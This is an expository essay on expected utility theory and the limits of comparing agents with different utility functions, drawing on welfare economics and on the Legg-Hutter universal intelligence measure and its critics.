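# Intelligence as expected utility, and the problem of comparing agents with different utility functions

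## Utility functions and what they leave open

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. It represents an agent's preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. The agent can be anything that makes choices, such as a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. Economists use the theory to model consumers and investors, and philosophers use it to ask how a rational person ought to choose.

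The theory also suggests that, if a utility function captures what an agent wants, one might measure the agent's intelligence by the utility it achieves on average. This is a sensible way to compare two agents with the same goal, but it doesn't work for agents with different goals, because a utility function has no natural zero or unit. This arbitrariness follows from a theorem of the 1940s, and the relevant half of the proof takes only a few lines.

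### Outcomes, gambles and policies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* opens with a person deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. Outcomes are the mutually exclusive ways things may turn out, and here there are three: the walker ends up dry with free hands, dry but carrying an umbrella, or wet. Suppose the chance of rain is 60%. Taking the umbrella guarantees the second outcome. Leaving it at home is a gamble, with a 60% chance of getting wet and a 40% chance of staying dry with free hands. A gamble (many authors write "lottery") is a list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to one, so a sure thing is also a gamble. The prizes in a gamble can themselves be gambles.

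A preference ordering ranks all the gambles from better to worse, with ties allowed. A utility function expresses this ranking in numbers. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum, over outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility. If the walker's utilities are 10 for dry and free, 5 for dry and encumbered, and 0 for wet, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so this walker should take it.

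Most agents act more than once and learn as they go. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every history of observations. Taking an umbrella whenever the morning sky is grey is a simple example. Together, the policy and the chances in the environment determine the probability of each outcome. Choosing a policy is therefore choosing a gamble, and results about gambles also apply to policies. An agent's average achieved utility is the expected value of its own utility function given how it actually behaves.

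Measuring how much difference the agent made also requires a baseline. This baseline, the default distribution, gives the probabilities of outcomes if the agent had not acted or had acted at random. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an essay that compares measures of how strongly an agent steers the world, defines it as what one would expect if the agent did not act or took some default action. Not acting and acting at random can give different baselines. For example, a walker who does nothing about the umbrella leaves it at home and gets wet 60% of the time, while one who tosses a coin to decide whether to take it gets wet only 30% of the time.

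### The axioms and the theorem

Few people could say by introspection whether staying dry is worth 5 or 6. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern relied instead on which of two gambles a person prefers. They showed that if these preferences meet certain conditions, they determine a numerical utility. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, lists the conditions as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

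Completeness means that, given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern granted that real people may fail this condition, and said that whether they do is a question of fact. Transitivity means that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent without it can lose money and get nothing in return. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom for free, and ends up with the original slice and a penny less.

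Continuity concerns three gambles, with one strictly between the other two. Some mixture of the best and the worst must beat the middle one, and some other mixture must lose to it. This excludes an outcome so terrible that the agent would refuse even the tiniest chance of it, whatever it stood to gain. (The word "strictly" matters. Li allows the middle gamble to tie with the best, and since no diluted mixture can beat a gamble as good as the best, only an agent indifferent to everything could meet the condition as Li writes it.)

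Independence is the most disputed condition. It requires that an agent who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it after both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. The economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which people tend to break this rule, and Arbital gives a simplified version. Most subjects prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with a coin toss added, where one side of the coin pays nothing. No utility function fits both answers, however much a person values the extra $4 million. So the theory describes many people only roughly, and the theorem applies to agents, real or ideal, that satisfy the axioms.

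Such an agent has a utility function u, and it prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility under u. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, formally prove that the axioms are both necessary and sufficient for such a function to exist.

A utility function is simple to construct when the number of outcomes is finite. A best outcome gets utility 1 and a worst outcome gets utility 0. For any outcome in between, the agent compares getting that outcome for certain with a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability s and the worst otherwise. The gamble is better at s = 1 and worse at s = 0, and the axioms imply that the agent finds the two options equally good at exactly one value of s, which is the outcome's utility.

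We can replace each outcome of any gamble with the equally good mixture of the best and worst outcomes. By independence, the agent is indifferent between the original gamble and the new one. The new gamble reduces to a single gamble between best and worst, and its chance of the best outcome is the original gamble's expected utility. Since the agent wants that chance to be as high as possible, it ranks all gambles by expected utility.

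### Why the numbers are not unique

Utilities of 1 and 0 for the two ends were a convenience. Let v be any other function that represents the same preferences, and let x be an outcome with indifference probability s. Two gambles that the agent finds equally good must have equal expected values under v, so

v(x) = s · v(best) + (1 − s) · v(worst).

The probability s is a fact about the agent's preferences and is the same in every representation. Once somebody has picked numbers for the best and worst outcomes, there is no freedom left in any of the others. For a second representation u, the same equation gives s = (u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)), and putting this into the equation for v yields

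v(x) = a · u(x) + b, where a = (v(best) − v(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)) and b = v(worst) − a · u(worst).

The constant a is positive because both differences are positive. Replacing u by au + b, with a greater than zero, is a positive affine transformation. It changes the unit and zero point of the utility scale but leaves the agent's preferences the same. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, proves the result using any two unequally ranked gambles as reference points, so it holds even when there is no best or worst gamble. An agent that is indifferent to everything is a degenerate case, since only constant functions represent its preferences.

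Conversely, if a is positive, u and au + b rank all gambles the same way. Because probabilities add up to one, the expected value of au + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b. The difference in expected utility between any two gambles is therefore multiplied by a, which doesn't change its sign.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern illustrated their method with a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. Suppose that u assigns 0 to milk, 3 to coffee and 4 to tea. Then this person finds coffee as good as a gamble with a 75% chance of tea and a 25% chance of milk. The table compares u with two altered versions, and its last column shows the expected value of a gamble with a 60% chance of tea and a 40% chance of milk.

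| Function | Milk | Coffee | Tea | 60% tea, 40% milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 10u + 7 | 7 | 37 | 47 | 31 |
| u squared | 0 | 9 | 16 | 9.6 |

Under u, coffee beats the gamble by 3 to 2.4. Under 10u + 7, it beats the gamble by 37 to 31, and by the argument above, every other choice between gambles also stays the same. Squaring u keeps tea above coffee and coffee above milk, but the gamble now beats coffee by 9.6 to 9. The same reversal occurs for any chance of tea between 56.25% and 75%. The squared numbers therefore describe a different agent, who ranks the drinks the same way but is more willing to gamble for tea.

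Positive affine transformations preserve ratios of utility differences, since b cancels in the subtraction and a in the division. The step from coffee to tea is one third of the step from milk to coffee under both u (1 against 3) and 10u + 7 (10 against 30), but seven ninths of it under the squared function. Positive affine transformations preserve little else. Replacing u with 10u + 7 changes the utility of milk from 0 to 7 and the difference between tea and coffee from 1 to 10. It also changes how sums compare, since the utilities of milk and coffee add up to coffee's utility under u (3) but not under 10u + 7 (44 against 37). Celsius and Fahrenheit are related by the same kind of transformation, so 20 °C is not "twice as warm" as 10 °C (the Fahrenheit readings are 68 and 50), though a rise of ten degrees Celsius is twice a rise of five on either scale.

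Buchak concludes in *Decision Theory* that the zero point of a utility function is not a real fact about the agent. Later versions of the theory don't supply a zero point either. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in a gamble as given. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that a rich enough set of preferences also fixes the agent's probabilities, but the utility function is still unique only up to a positive affine transformation. Preferences determine even less in the version that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. The zero and the unit can be chosen freely for each agent, and von Neumann and Morgenstern noted that they had found no basis for comparing the utilities of different individuals.

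### Ordinal and cardinal information

Numbers are ordinal when only their order matters. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, topaz has 8 and talc has 1 because topaz scratches talc, and any other numbers in the same order would work as well. Utilities are ordinal for an agent that never faces a gamble, so if u is never negative, u squared represents the agent's preferences as well as u does.

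Choosing between gambles requires more than a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a second set of utilities for the umbrella example: 8 for dry and free, 4 for dry and encumbered, and 2 for wet. The order is the same as with 10, 5 and 0, and the chance of rain is still 60%. But leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so this walker should leave it. The step from encumbered to free is as large as the step from wet to encumbered for the first walker, and twice as large for the second. Economists call information about the relative size of such steps cardinal.

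Most decision theorists today use cardinal utility to represent preferences alone, not amounts of satisfaction, although utilitarian philosophers such as Jeremy Bentham used the word "utility" for pleasure or happiness. Placing coffee three quarters of the way from milk to tea on a person's utility scale describes which gambles that person would accept. The placement already includes the person's attitude to risk, and it does not by itself measure how much the person enjoys coffee.

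### Reading a utility function off behaviour

The theorem does not require an agent to consult its utility function. The function summarises the agent's preferences, which show up in its choices. Arbital gives the example of a hospital administrator, Robert, who spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as possible. He accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, with no options in between. An observer can describe him equally well as pricing a life at $510,000 or at $590,000. Robert may have no such figure in mind, and may think it indecent to have one.

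Philosophers disagree about whether a utility function is anything more than such a description. Buchak separates two questions. One is whether preferences define utility or only give evidence of it, and the other is whether utility corresponds to something psychologically real, such as strength of desire, or is only a convenient way to write preferences down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several philosophers also object that being representable by a utility function is not the same as having one. An agent that can be described as maximising expected utility with orderly beliefs can also be described as having disorderly beliefs and maximising something else. The mathematics above doesn't require settling these disputes, but they matter when somebody claims to have found a goal inside a system. A chess program may contain code that scores positions, but the score is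 a utility function in the theorem's sense only if its expected value matches the program's choices.

The theorem starts from the agent's preferences between all possible gambles, including many it will never be offered, but in practice an observer sees only a finite number of choices. Many utility functions will fit those choices, and they can differ in far more than their zero point and unit, so anyone inferring goals from behaviour needs another reason to favour one candidate. Simplicity is a common reason, and description complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the usual way to make it exact. The description complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A program of a few words can print a million zeros, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The length depends somewhat on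 the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages the difference never exceeds a fixed number of bits. By this measure, a utility function that counts the paperclips in each outcome is much simpler than one that assigns an arbitrary number to each of a million outcomes.

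## Why average achieved utility cannot rank agents with different goals

The case for measuring intelligence by average achieved utility starts from the common idea that an intelligent agent is good at getting what it wants. The measure favours no particular goal and counts only results, so it doesn't matter whether the agent succeeds by planning, by trained habit or by some method nobody has thought of. Averaging keeps a single lucky or unlucky outcome from determining the score. For example, a gambler who stakes everything on a 1% chance might win, but the policy of making such bets may still have a poor average.

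### Two agents with the same goal

Suppose two machines make paperclips in the same circumstances and share a utility function u. One averages 0.6 and the other 0.5. Any positive affine transformation of u applies to both averages, so the better machine stays ahead. Under 10u + 7, for example, the averages become 13 and 12.

The percentage by which one machine leads the other depends on the scale. An average of 0.6 is 20% higher than 0.5, but if the same averages are rescaled to 13 and 12, the lead is only about 8%. The ratio between the machines' gains over a baseline is the same on every scale. If the average would have been 0.4 with no machine running, the better machine gained 0.2 and the other gained 0.1, so the better machine's gain is twice as large.

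### Two agents with different goals

Suppose one machine makes paperclips and another makes staples. The paperclip maker averages 0.6 on its own utility function, and the staple maker averages 0.5 on its own. Doubling the staple maker's utility function raises its average to 1.0, and adding 0.2 to the function instead raises its average to 0.7. Either change puts the staple maker ahead without altering any choice it makes. If average achieved utility measured intelligence, rescaling or shifting the function would be enough to make the staple maker more intelligent than the paperclip maker.

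The size of the gap between the two averages does not matter, because an analyst can give the staple maker any average, such as a million or minus a million, by adding a constant to its utility function. The two averages therefore contain no information about which machine is better at its job.

Nothing in either machine's preferences favours one exchange rate between paperclips and staples over another. If we count objects, one paperclip is worth one staple. If we count by weight, a paperclip is worth many staples, because it weighs many times as much. Counting by the time each takes to make gives yet another rate.

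### The zero and the unit

Adding a constant to a utility function moves its zero, and doubling the function changes its unit. Measuring each agent's gain over its baseline makes the choice of zero irrelevant. Suppose that with neither machine running, the average would be 0.4 on the paperclip function and 0.2 on the staple function. The paperclip maker has then gained 0.2 and the staple maker 0.3. Adding a constant to the staple function raises the achieved average and the baseline equally, so the gain stays at 0.3. But the unit is still arbitrary, and halving the staple function cuts the staple maker's gain to 0.15, below the paperclip maker's 0.2.

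Dividing by the baseline instead cancels the effect of rescaling a utility function, but not the effect of adding a constant. The paperclip maker achieves 1.5 times its baseline and the staple maker 2.5 times. Doubling the staple function doesn't change the staple maker's ratio, but adding 1 raises its achieved utility from 0.5 to 1.5 and its baseline from 0.2 to 1.2, so the ratio drops to 1.25.

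Changing the scale of an agent's utility function does not change whether the agent did better or worse than its baseline. So if the paperclip maker beats its baseline while the staple maker jams and falls below its own, the difference between them is real. But this ranking is very coarse, and it cannot rank two agents that both beat their baselines.

### A test from measurement theory

*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) gives a general test for whether we can learn anything about the things measured by comparing their numbers. It calls a numerical statement meaningful if and only if every permitted rescaling of the measurements leaves its truth or falsity unchanged. The permitted rescalings depend on the kind of scale. Counts, such as the number of people in a room, allow none. Weights allow a change of unit. Ordinary thermometers, calendar dates and cardinal utility allow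 a change of both unit and zero point, and measurement theorists call these interval scales.

A ratio of two temperatures fails the test because it differs between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but a comparison of averages on one scale passes. If January's average high is above February's in Fahrenheit, it is also higher in Celsius, for the same reason that two paperclip makers keep their order when their shared utility function is rescaled.

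Naming the scale would avoid the ambiguity, since "1.10 times as hot in Fahrenheit" is either true or false. But as Suppes and Zinnes point out, it describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. The choice is arbitrary because no meteorological experiment could distinguish Fahrenheit from Celsius. Likewise, an analyst can stipulate a scale on which the staple maker averages 0.5, but none of the staple maker's choices between gambles would distinguish that scale from one with every utility doubled.

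When two quantities have separate scales, an analyst can rescale either one without changing the other. If a man is 180 centimetres tall and weighs 80 kilograms, the number for his height is larger than the number for his weight, but in metres and grams the numbers are 1.8 and 80,000. Two agents' utility functions are like height and weight in this respect, because neither agent's preferences tie its scale to the other's. The table applies the test to some statements about two agents, A and B.

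| Statement | A and B share a utility function | A and B have different utility functions |
|---|---|---|
| A's average achieved utility is higher than B's | Meaningful | Not meaningful |
| A's average is 20% higher than B's | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |
| A gained more over its baseline than B did | Meaningful | Not meaningful |
| A gained twice as much over its baseline as B did | Meaningful | Not meaningful |
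| A beat its baseline and B did not | Meaningful | Meaningful |

Suppes and Zinnes concede that their test may be necessary but not sufficient. A comparison can hold under every rescaling and still have little to do with intelligence.

### Scoring both agents by one function

Scoring both machines on the paperclip function is a comparison of this kind, and it passes the test because any rescaling applies to both scores. The paperclip maker averages 0.6. Suppose the staple maker bends every paperclip it finds into staples and so averages only 0.1, less than the 0.4 that would result if neither machine ran. On the staple function, the staple maker scores higher, averaging 0.5 compared with, say, 0.1 for the paperclip maker.

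Each machine outscores the other when its own goal is the standard, so the scores mainly show how far an agent's goal agrees with the function someone chose to judge it by. Greater skill can even lower an agent's score. The better the staple maker becomes at finding wire, the fewer paperclips are left, so an expert staple maker would rank below a clumsy one when judged by paperclips.

If we score each agent by the sum of the two utility functions, the ranking depends on the relative size of their units. The paperclip maker scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and the staple maker scores 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. If we first double the staple function, the totals become 0.8 and 1.1, so the staple maker ranks higher. The choice of zero doesn't affect the ranking, because adding a constant to either function changes both totals equally.

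### Why a range from 0 to 1 does not help

Keeping utilities between 0 and 1, as all the initial scores in these examples were, does not fix their scale, so they cannot be compared like percentages. Halving the paperclip function keeps it between 0 and 1 but cuts the paperclip maker's average from 0.6 to 0.3, below the staple maker's 0.5.

A stricter rule assigns 0 to every agent's worst outcome and 1 to its best. This fixes the zero and the unit of each utility function, but only by convention. The rule treats the difference between worst and best as equally large for every agent, and one agent's preferences provide no evidence about how large that difference is for another.

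The score also depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose the staple maker's utility is proportional to the number of staples, the list runs from 0 to 1,000 staples, and the machine averages 500. Its score is then 0.5. Adding an outcome with 10,000 staples, which the machine cannot reach, lowers its score to 0.05, even though the machine has not changed. An agent that always prefers one more staple has no best outcome to assign the value 1. Such a rule is a normalisation, and any justification for it must come from something other than the agents' preferences.

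### The same problem in welfare economics

Economists met this problem when they asked whether one person's gain outweighs another's loss. Many English economists of the early twentieth century held that an extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving money from rich to poor raises total utility if production does not fall. Robbins (1932) attacked this argument in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. He accepted that each person values additional income less as they get more of it, but denied that this shows anything about how one person's satisfaction compares with another's.

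Robbins's main argument was that no test could settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. A and B may each claim to be more satisfied, and a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction. By contrast, if two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, they can ask A or watch A choose.

Robbins objected to presenting such comparisons as science, but he did not want people to stop making them. Western democracies assume for purposes of public finance that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, and he was willing to accept this as a convenient assumption. If somebody claimed that members of his own caste enjoyed a given income ten times as much as other people, Robbins thought we could find the claim hateful but could not refute it. In a 1938 comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997),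 he called the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod very slender.

Economists largely accepted Robbins's view, as Sen (1999) recounts in *The Possibility of Social Choice*. They could still call a change that benefits everyone an improvement, but most policies make some people worse off. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings into a social ranking can meet a short list of mild conditions, including that no single person dictates the result. Sen showed that replacing rankings with cardinal utilities does not remove the impossibility if comparisons between people are still not allowed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives each agent a cardinal utility but no way to compare utilities between agents.

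Comparisons between persons remove the impossibility, and different comparisons permit different social rankings. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) distinguishes comparisons of utility levels from comparisons of utility differences. Choosing the policy with the largest sum of utilities requires a common unit, so that one person's gain can offset another's loss, but no common zero. Choosing the policy whose worst-off person is best off, as John Rawls's theory of justice recommends, requires comparing levels to identify who is worst off. *On Weights and Measures* (Sen, 1977) describes the underlying principle as a constraint on information. If a judgement must stay the same whenever a certain kind of information changes, it cannot use that information. Ranking agents by average achieved utility compares levels, while ranking them by gains over a baseline compares differences.

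Harsanyi believed that people can make both kinds of comparison. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert will consider which friend would enjoy it most, and Harsanyi saw no reason to call this meaningless. He argued that if everyone had the same utility function, each person could judge another's position by imagining being in it. He attributed the differences between people to their upbringing, genes and experience. He therefore proposed an extended utility function V, which takes a person's position and psychological traits as inputs and is the same for everybody. Our estimates of V are poor, so our comparisons will often be wrong, but they must be meaningful to be wrong at all. He allowed that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much the admirers of a very esoteric form of abstract art enjoy it.

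Choices alone cannot determine V. If we double V for people with one set of traits and leave it unchanged for everyone else, it predicts the same choices but gives different comparisons between people. Harsanyi therefore needs further evidence to link the scales. He notes that, with cardinal utilities, it would be enough to find two unequally good situations for one person and, for each, a situation for another person that is exactly as good. Similarly, we can convert any temperature between Celsius and Fahrenheit once we know that water freezes at 0 °C or 32 °F and boils at 100 °C or 212 °F. We can find those matches by putting both kinds of thermometer in the same water, but no one has found an outcome for the paperclip maker that is known to be exactly as good as some outcome for the staple maker.

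We may not need an exact conversion. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, looked for a middle way between full comparability and none. He later gave the example of the emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the other Romans' combined loss. We can be confident of this without knowing exactly how one person's utility converts into another's. Similarly, if one gain is 0.2 and the other is 0.3 times an unknown conversion factor, the second is larger whenever the factor exceeds two thirds. We could therefore tell which gain is larger if we knew that the factor was between 1 and 2, but not if we knew only that it was between 0.5 and 2.

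Pivato (2009) develops this approach in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. If Zara and her family are safe and healthy while Juan and his family are suffering in a concentration camp, few would dispute that Zara is better off. If their circumstances are similar, there may be no answer. Pivato therefore uses an incomplete ordering, which ranks some pairs of people and leaves others unranked. A pair may be unranked because we don't know who is better off, or because there is no fact to know. Crude comparisons are still enough for many decisions, such as whether to pay for disaster relief. Pivato also argues that people already compare different minds, because their past and future selves have different preferences from their present selves. For example, they remember being happier at university than at school, or decide whether to undergo psychotherapy.

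### From welfare to competence

Sen's analysis of information applies unchanged to competence, because it depends on which rescalings are permitted, not on what the numbers measure. Robbins's distinction between orders and magnitudes also applies. An observer can test whether the staple maker prefers one gamble to another, but not whether its utility of 0.5 is less than the paperclip maker's 0.6.

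An engineer with the complete plans of both machines could predict everything they do and still have no common scale for their utilities, so the problem is not the lack of access to other minds that worried Robbins. If the staple maker's program stores a utility for each outcome and picks the action with the highest expected value, the engineer can double every stored number without changing the machine's behavior.

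Harsanyi's defence is also of little use here. It relies on psychological laws that all humans share, and machines of different designs may share none. More importantly, even a successful comparison would measure satisfaction rather than competence. A person who delights intensely in an ordinary afternoon might have far more utility, in Harsanyi's sense, than a brilliant but gloomy engineer who achieves nearly all her goals. Similarly, caring twice as much about staples does not make an agent twice as competent, even if doubling its utility function represents a real change in how much it cares. The philosopher Nebel has developed a framework that separates real changes in well-being from changes in the unit of measurement, but neither kind of change is a change in competence.

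Pivato's evidence has the same limitation, since Zara may owe her safety to where she was born. His incomplete ordering is more promising. Most people would call a skilled engineer more capable than a thermostat despite their different goals, and would hesitate to rank an engineer against a diplomat. But they base these judgements on the range of problems each can solve, not on average achieved utility.

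Welfare economists can also defend a common scale as fair, because it may seem right to give each person's interests equal weight. A paperclip maker has no comparable claim to an equal score, so a common scale for competence needs a different defence.

Sen argues that comparisons between persons need not be comparisons of mental states. Rawls compared people's shares of primary goods, which are resources useful for almost any aim, and Sen prefers to compare people's capability to live well. One could similarly compare agents by what they can do or what resources they can acquire, without comparing their utilities. But quality of life includes health, wealth, freedom and much else, and Pivato warns that anyone who combines these into a single index must justify using the same weights for people with very different goals.

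## Testing every agent on the same rewards

The paperclip maker and the staple maker each have their own goal and therefore their own utility scale. An examiner can avoid this problem by setting the goal. Legg and Hutter (2007) built a measure of intelligence this way in *Universal Intelligence*. They reduced experts' definitions of intelligence to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" (quoted in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, 2026), then turned that phrase into a formula.

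### A goal that comes with the test

The method resembles animal psychology, where experimenters can't explain a task to a rat and so reward the right behaviour with food. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's task is always to collect as much reward as possible, but it must find out what leads to reward. One environment might reward winning at chess and another solving a puzzle.

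In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a reward if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head, because that is right half the time, while "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

Rewards could add up to infinity over an endless run. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards by a constant factor per step. But with a factor of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks need longer plans. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.

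Their playground slide example shows how such an environment can still require planning. Resting at the bottom at step k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives no reward, but the agent slides down at the next step, and a slide at step k gives 2^(−k). Climbing and then sliding therefore gives more than five times the reward of resting for two steps, but an agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom.

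### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent with policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that the policy π earns in it, and K(μ) is the environment's description complexity. The sum includes every environment that meets the limit on total reward and whose probabilities a program can compute. These environments can involve chance, since a very short program can state the probabilities of a fair coin even though no program can predict its flips.

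The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, and each additional bit of complexity halves it. Since there are infinitely many environments, equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the data is the best. On an intelligence test, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a certain fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and continues with 58. With these weights, agents that on average bet on the simple pattern score higher. The weights add up to at most 1, as Hibbard (2008) points out in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, so the score always lies between 0 and 1.

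Complexity is different from difficulty. An environment may have intricate rules and still pay the full reward whatever the agent does.

A specialist does badly on this measure. IBM's Deep Blue played superb chess but could do nothing else, and chess has a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed, and usually repeats the action that brought the most reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It treats each environment's weight as the probability of being in that environment, revises these probabilities as it observes more, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

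No computer can run AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score, because no program can compute description complexity in general. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which presents the score as a formal definition of machine intelligence, regards this as the main difficulty, but still expects that more computing power and data would raise an agent's score, given the right algorithms. The measure does not reward agents for using fewer resources. Legg and Hutter would count an impossibly large table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it worked in enough environments. The AI researcher Pei Wang, by contrast, defines intelligence as adapting to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources.

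### What the common signal fixes

The formula does not include the agent's own utility function, so rescaling that function cannot change the score. Within one environment, changing the zero point or unit of the reward scale applies equally to both agents, as it does for two paperclip makers who share a goal.

The limit on total reward keeps the sum finite and stops any environment from contributing more than its weight. It does not determine a unit, because rewards that total at most 1 still do so after somebody halves them. This matters when the formula adds up results from different environments. The table gives a toy version with three environments and two agents, A and B. (Real environments would have much longer descriptions.)

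| Environment | Complexity | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Card game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.525 | 0.500 |

A's total is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.525, and B's is 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.5, so A ranks higher. If we halve all the rewards in the coin game and keep the weights, the best way to play stays the same, and A still outscores B in that game by the same ratio. But A's total falls to 0.325 and B's to 0.35, so B now ranks higher. Halving the rewards has the same effect as cutting the coin game's weight from 1/2 to 1/4.

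Shifting the zero point of an environment's rewards does not change how the agents rank. If the maze gives every agent an extra 0.1 on entry, both agents' totals rise by 0.025. The sum therefore needs a common unit across environments but not a common zero, and the same is true when summing utilities across people.

In the full formula, an analyst cannot simply halve the coin game's rewards, because the version with halved rewards is a separate environment with its own weight. The sum includes both versions, along with every other computable rescaling that respects the limit. The coin game's influence therefore depends on which of its versions have short descriptions. Weighting by description length makes the score definite once someone has chosen a programming language, although Hibbard showed that a contrived choice can give one environment almost all the influence. But a short description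 is no evidence that a unit of reward in the coin game should equal a unit in the maze.

Critics have also objected to the weights on other grounds. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Hibbard observes that a short program is preferable when an agent is trying to explain what it has seen. In this test, however, the programs are problems for the agent to solve, and longer ones tend to be harder, so perhaps they should count for more. But with infinitely many environments and a finite total weight, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero.

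Hibbard also tried a finite version in which all environments with the same number of states have equal weight and no environment returns to an earlier state. He proved that every agent then gets the same score, because an environment's past behaviour doesn't help predict what it will do next. Such a test can therefore distinguish agents only if the weights are unequal.

A finite list of tasks at least makes the score computable. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which relates intelligence to energy use, replaces the infinite sum with a set of tasks, each with a difficulty weight and a performance score from 0 to 1. Somebody then has to choose the tasks and weights. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) also defines general intelligence by a broad range of goals and environments, but denies that it is a single capacity. AI systems can be superhuman in some domains and worse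 than people in others, so the choice of weights can easily decide which of two such systems ranks higher.

### Letting the environments vote

One can avoid exchange rates between environments by ignoring the size of each win. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, treats environments as voters in an election between two agents. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more total reward in it, or declares a tie. A lead of 10,000 counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by arguing that every environment has an equivalent in which all rewards are 10,000 times as large. In the toy example, B wins two environments and A wins one, and changing the zero or unit of reward in any of them doesn't alter its vote.

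Combining the environments' votes into one ranking is harder. Suppose one environment ranks three agents A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. By majority vote, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Arrow's theorem shows that with finitely many voters, any rule that meets his other conditions lets one voter dictate the result. Using a single environment's ranking would be a poor test of intelligence, because an agent that blindly replays another's actions would earn the same reward in that environment. This holds for agents and environments without randomness, the only kind Alexander considers.

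With infinitely many voters, a dictator is no longer inevitable. Alexander uses a theorem of 1972 by Kirman and Sondermann, which links the acceptable voting rules to objects called ultrafilters. An ultrafilter specifies which sets of environments are winning blocs, meaning that their agreement decides the election. It has four properties:

- The empty set is not a winning bloc.
- Any set that contains a winning bloc is also a winning bloc.
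- The overlap of two winning blocs is a winning bloc.
- For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others is a winning bloc.

If the ultrafilter is free, no single environment is a winning bloc, so there is no dictator. The rule about overlaps prevents circular results. If A beats B throughout one winning bloc and B beats C throughout another, then A beats C throughout their overlap, which is also a winning bloc.

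Nobody can carry out this comparison in general, because mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but also that nobody can exhibit one. The rules also imply that, if no environment appears twice on the list, removing any finite number of them never changes the result. An agent could therefore fail in every environment that anyone will ever build and still win the comparison. Alexander criticises the Legg-Hutter score for the opposite bias. It depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

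Voting also does not reward versatility. Suppose that one specialist excels when the first observation is an even number and another excels when it is odd. A third agent checks the first observation and then copies the right specialist. Alexander proves that this agent only ties with one of the two. Either the even environments or the odd ones form a winning bloc, and success in the rest does not affect the comparison. The other half may be the winning bloc under a different ultrafilter, so the comparison depends on the choice of winning blocs instead of the choice of weights.

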